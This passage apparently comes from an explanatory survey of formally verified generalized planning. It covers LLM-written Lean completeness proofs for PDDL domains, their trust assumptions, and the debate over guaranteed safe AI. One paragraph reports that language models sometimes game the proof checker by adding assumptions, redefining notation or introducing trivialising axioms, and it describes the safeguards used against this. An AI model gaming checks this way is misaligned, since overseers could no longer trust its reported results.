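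The system confirmed that all seven abstractions tested were sound, taking 3.5 to 10.2 seconds for each. But the tasks were simple, such as clearing one block, walking to the corner of a grid, or delivering goods with a single vehicle. Users also had to supply the abstraction, its connection to the real actions, and the constraints on states. A failed check wouldn't prove an abstraction unsound, because the conditions it checks are stricter than necessary. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) describes how to build sound abstractions automatically, again for a restricted class of problems.

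Language models can write general programs for more complicated domains. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had the models write a strategy in pseudocode, correct it using feedback from a plan validator, and turn it into a Python program. The best version solved 82% of test instances on average across 17 domains. The researchers then analysed the programs from two of the models that had perfect scores, and concluded that these programs solve every instance that the domain's problem generator can produce. The analysis was manual, so someone would have to repeat it for each new program.

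### Turning a planning domain into a theorem

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) automated the proof as well. They used Lean, a programming language that also lets users state and prove theorems about their programs. A proof is valid only if Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, accepts it.

A program first translates the PDDL domain into Lean without using a language model. The translation represents objects as numbers and predicates as functions that return true or false. Each action becomes two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects. When the man in Spanner walks, for example, the effect function records his new location, removes the old one and leaves everything else unchanged.

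GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, then writes a program called solve, which takes an initial state s and a goal g and returns a plan. The model also has to prove this theorem:

*For every s and g that satisfy the domain constraints, each action in solve(s, g) is applicable when its turn comes, and the final state satisfies g.*

The theorem doesn't limit the number of objects or the length of the plan. It covers both validity and success, so a program that returned an empty plan for a difficult instance would not satisfy it.

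### The Spanner program and its constraints

In Spanner, each spanner can tighten only one nut. The program that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote has about 100 lines and works as follows:

1. Pick up every usable spanner at the current location.
2. Walk to the next location and repeat until the path ends.
3. For each loose nut, find a usable spanner among those carried and tighten the nut with it.

In one small instance, the man starts in a shed at one end of a path, and two nuts are at the gate at the other end. Two locations between them have one spanner each. The program returns three walking actions, two pick-ups and two tightening actions. A longer path or more nuts only adds repetitions of the same steps.

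The program would fail on some instances that the PDDL description allows, so the researchers wrote constraints to exclude them. The table gives some examples.

| Constraint | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| There are at least as many spanners as nuts | The man could run out of spanners |
| The path has no cycles | The man could walk in circles and never reach the gate |
| Every nut is loose at the start | A nut could be neither loose nor tightened, and no action could then tighten it |
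| The goal is to tighten every nut | The goal could require the man to be back in the shed |

With these constraints, a proof can use two inductions. One shows that, after each location, the man carries every usable spanner he has passed. The other shows that tightening a nut uses up only one spanner, so enough remain for the other nuts.

Lean normally requires a guarantee that a function will finish, so the program limits the number of walking steps to the number of objects in the instance. A path without cycles always needs fewer steps than that. If the limit were fixed at 500 steps, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. A proof therefore rules out the kind of hidden size limit that finite tests can miss.

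### Proofs for 12 of 13 domains

The researchers ran each program on six small instances and checked its plans with VAL. In ten of the 13 domains, the first version passed all six tests. In the other three, GPT-5.6 Sol needed one correction.

The proofs were harder. In the basic method, the model writes the whole proof at once and revises it if Lean reports an error. This worked in seven domains. In the other six, the model output a message that a complete proof was too complex to write in one go.

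The researchers then switched to an iterative method, in which the model first writes an outline of lemmas, or smaller theorems, and can leave some unproven at first. Lean checks the definitions and lemmas one at a time, so the model can correct an error without rewriting the parts that already work. This method produced proofs for five of the remaining six domains.

In the table, an exchange is one request to the model and its reply. The next column counts the definitions, lemmas and theorems the model wrote for the proof. The times include writing both the program and the proof.

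| Domain | Method | Exchanges for the proof | Definitions, lemmas and theorems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Basic | 3 | 9 | 9 min |
| Ferry | Basic | 3 | 7 | 12 min |
| Hiking | Basic | 2 | 16 | 12 min |
| Delivery | Basic | 3 | 15 | 13 min |
| Grippers | Basic | 3 | 23 | 13 min |
| Logistics | Basic | 3 | 46 | 20 min |
| Satellite | Basic | 4 | 17 | 27 min |
| Miconic | Iterative | 11 | 27 | 25 min |
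| Blocksworld | Iterative | 24 | 42 | 30 min |
| Goldminer | Iterative | 36 | 71 | 47 min |
| Spanner | Iterative | 36 | 46 | 49 min |
| Rovers | Iterative | 45 | 66 | 54 min |
| Transport | Both | No proof | – | – |

These domains are much more varied than the ones earlier automatic proofs covered. Logistics, for example, now includes any number of trucks and aeroplanes, while Cui and colleagues checked a version with a single vehicle.

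Rovers is the most surprising success, because the earlier study's best Python program for it solved only 60% of the test instances. Rovers was also the only one of the 13 domains for which the researchers had not shown by hand that any program was complete. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer language model, because the researchers also checked the old strategies and revised them where necessary.

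The choice of domains makes the overall success rate look somewhat better than it might otherwise. Stein and colleagues left out four of the 17 domains in the earlier study. Omitting Gripper probably matters little, because it was very similar to Grippers. They omitted Beluga because language models struggle to find a general program for it, and Minigrid and VisitAll because it was hard to specify which instances have a solution. In the earlier version of VisitAll, for example, missing cells can cut off part of the grid. If the constraints admit even one unsolvable instance, the theorem is false for any program.

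### Transport: perfect tests without a proof

GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a program for Transport, in which vehicles deliver packages, but neither method produced a proof. The program solved all 60 easy and medium instances from the 2023 planning competition. The reported test didn't include the 30 hard instances, which have up to 200 packages.

If a deployment's problems were drawn the same way as these 60, the result would give 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than about 5% of them. There are reasons to expect a lower failure rate. The medium instances are much larger than the six used to correct the program, and a short program with general loops is unlikely to stop working just above the largest tested size. Stein, Hodel and colleagues had also shown by hand that earlier Python programs for Transport solve every instance from its generator, and the new program started from one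 of the strategies in that study, revised if necessary.

Even so, the new program could contain a mistake that the old ones didn't. A person could implement the same strategic choice correctly in one program but mishandle an unusual combination of roads and vehicles in another. The tests would reveal the mistake only if one of the 60 instances contained that combination.

The missing proof isn't evidence of a mistake either. The program may well be complete, with a proof that was too difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer needs no further tests to establish that the Ferry program works with 1,000 cars in the given model, but does need to test the Transport program with more packages.

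Testing is still useful after a proof, because the theorem doesn't bound the program's running time, its memory use or the number of unnecessary actions in its plans. A program could be provably complete but too slow to use on an instance with 1,000 objects.

### What people supplied and what they must trust

The researchers supplied the PDDL domains, the strategies, the domain constraints and six debugging instances per domain. They also supplied invariants, which are conditions that stay true after every action. In Spanner, one invariant is that every nut is either loose or tightened. GPT-5.6 Sol had to prove that each action preserves the invariants, so Lean would reject an invariant that an action could break.

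An invariant can still be too strict. The theorem covers only initial states that satisfy the invariants, so an unnecessary condition can exclude instances that matter in practice. Lean cannot detect this, because the theorem is still true for the remaining instances.

In an extreme case, a mistake in the constraints can exclude every instance. For example, if a typing error required more spanners than there are objects, no instance could satisfy the constraints, and the theorem would be true of any program, including one that does nothing. Developers can guard against this by checking that realistic instances satisfy the constraints.

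Language models sometimes write code that Lean accepts but that doesn't prove the intended result. They might add an assumption to the theorem, change the meaning of its notation or introduce an axiom that makes the proof trivial. Stein and colleagues therefore rejected custom notation, checked that the exact theorem was present and allowed only Lean's standard axioms. Finally, they rebuilt each proof from scratch and ran it through a separate checker.

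Users also have to trust Lean's kernel and the translation from PDDL. The researchers argue mathematically that a plan works in the Lean version exactly when it works in the PDDL version. But a Python program does the translation, and the completeness proofs in Lean don't cover errors in that program.

Users don't have to trust GPT-5.6 Sol, because the kernel rejects the proof if the model makes a mistake in it. The model writes the planning program once and takes no part in solving individual instances. The method works because the program is readable, with explicit loops and conditions. It doesn't verify GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and it can't be applied directly to a graph network that has learned to solve problems with hundreds of blocks.

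### When the proven model doesn't match the world

Every proof in this section depends on an action model and a set of instances, and either can be wrong, even in a standard benchmark. Francès and colleagues found an error in the usual action model for Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers between floors. The model allowed a passenger who had reached the right floor to reappear on the original one. The researchers corrected this error before proving their policy correct.

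Instances can also fall outside the constraints. The Python programs for Ferry work with any number of cars and ports, as long as no car is on the boat at the start and the goal doesn't specify the boat's final position. These restrictions come from the problem generator. A real ferry system that restarted after a power cut might start with a car on board, and the hand proof wouldn't cover that case, even with only one car.

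A learned action model makes such a mismatch more likely. The faulty Blocksworld model described earlier allows a block to be stacked on a covered one. Someone could prove in Lean that a program solves instances of every size under that model, but in the real domain the program would fail the first time it tried to stack a block on a covered one.

A safe action model would avoid this problem. If the assumptions of the safe learning algorithm SAM hold, a program that provably solves every instance in a set under a SAM model also solves them in the true domain. The translation into Lean supports preconditions that require facts to be true or false, the kind SAM learns.

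A cautious model may make a completeness proof impossible. For example, if SAM had observed only two-block towers, a developer would have to limit the theorem to goals with such towers or collect more observations.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

The same gap between a model and the world is central to a debate about AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the model. In the Spanner example, the PDDL domain serves as the world model, the theorem as the specification and Lean's kernel as the verifier.

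In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He argued that they could at best provide guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. A proof could be correct for a model that left out an important physical process, and so give a false sense of security.

Supporters of the approach accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but they value stating the assumptions explicitly because other people can then inspect and challenge them. A world model can also allow several possible outcomes or give probabilities rather than predict everything exactly. The verifier can then prove a bound on the risk instead of complete safety.

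Allowing more outcomes makes the model more likely to include what really happens, but it makes useful proofs harder. If a block might fall whenever the hand moves it, a developer may still be able to prove that a program never puts too many blocks on a weak shelf, but not that it finishes a tower, because the model allows the block to fall every time. Proving that it finishes would require another assumption, such as a limit on the number of failures or a probability for each one, and that assumption could be wrong too.

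The disagreement therefore depends partly on the setting. A warehouse operator can mark storage locations, standardise containers and keep people out of certain areas, so that the warehouse matches its model more closely. A household robot encounters unfamiliar objects and people whose behaviour is hard to specify. The proofs by Stein and colleagues weaken the objection that proofs take too much expert work, at least for small, well-defined domains, but they don't make it easier to model a household accurately.

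A system can also stop when the state it observes after an action differs from the one its model predicted. This can limit the damage from a wrong model, but it detects the error only after an action has had an unexpected effect.
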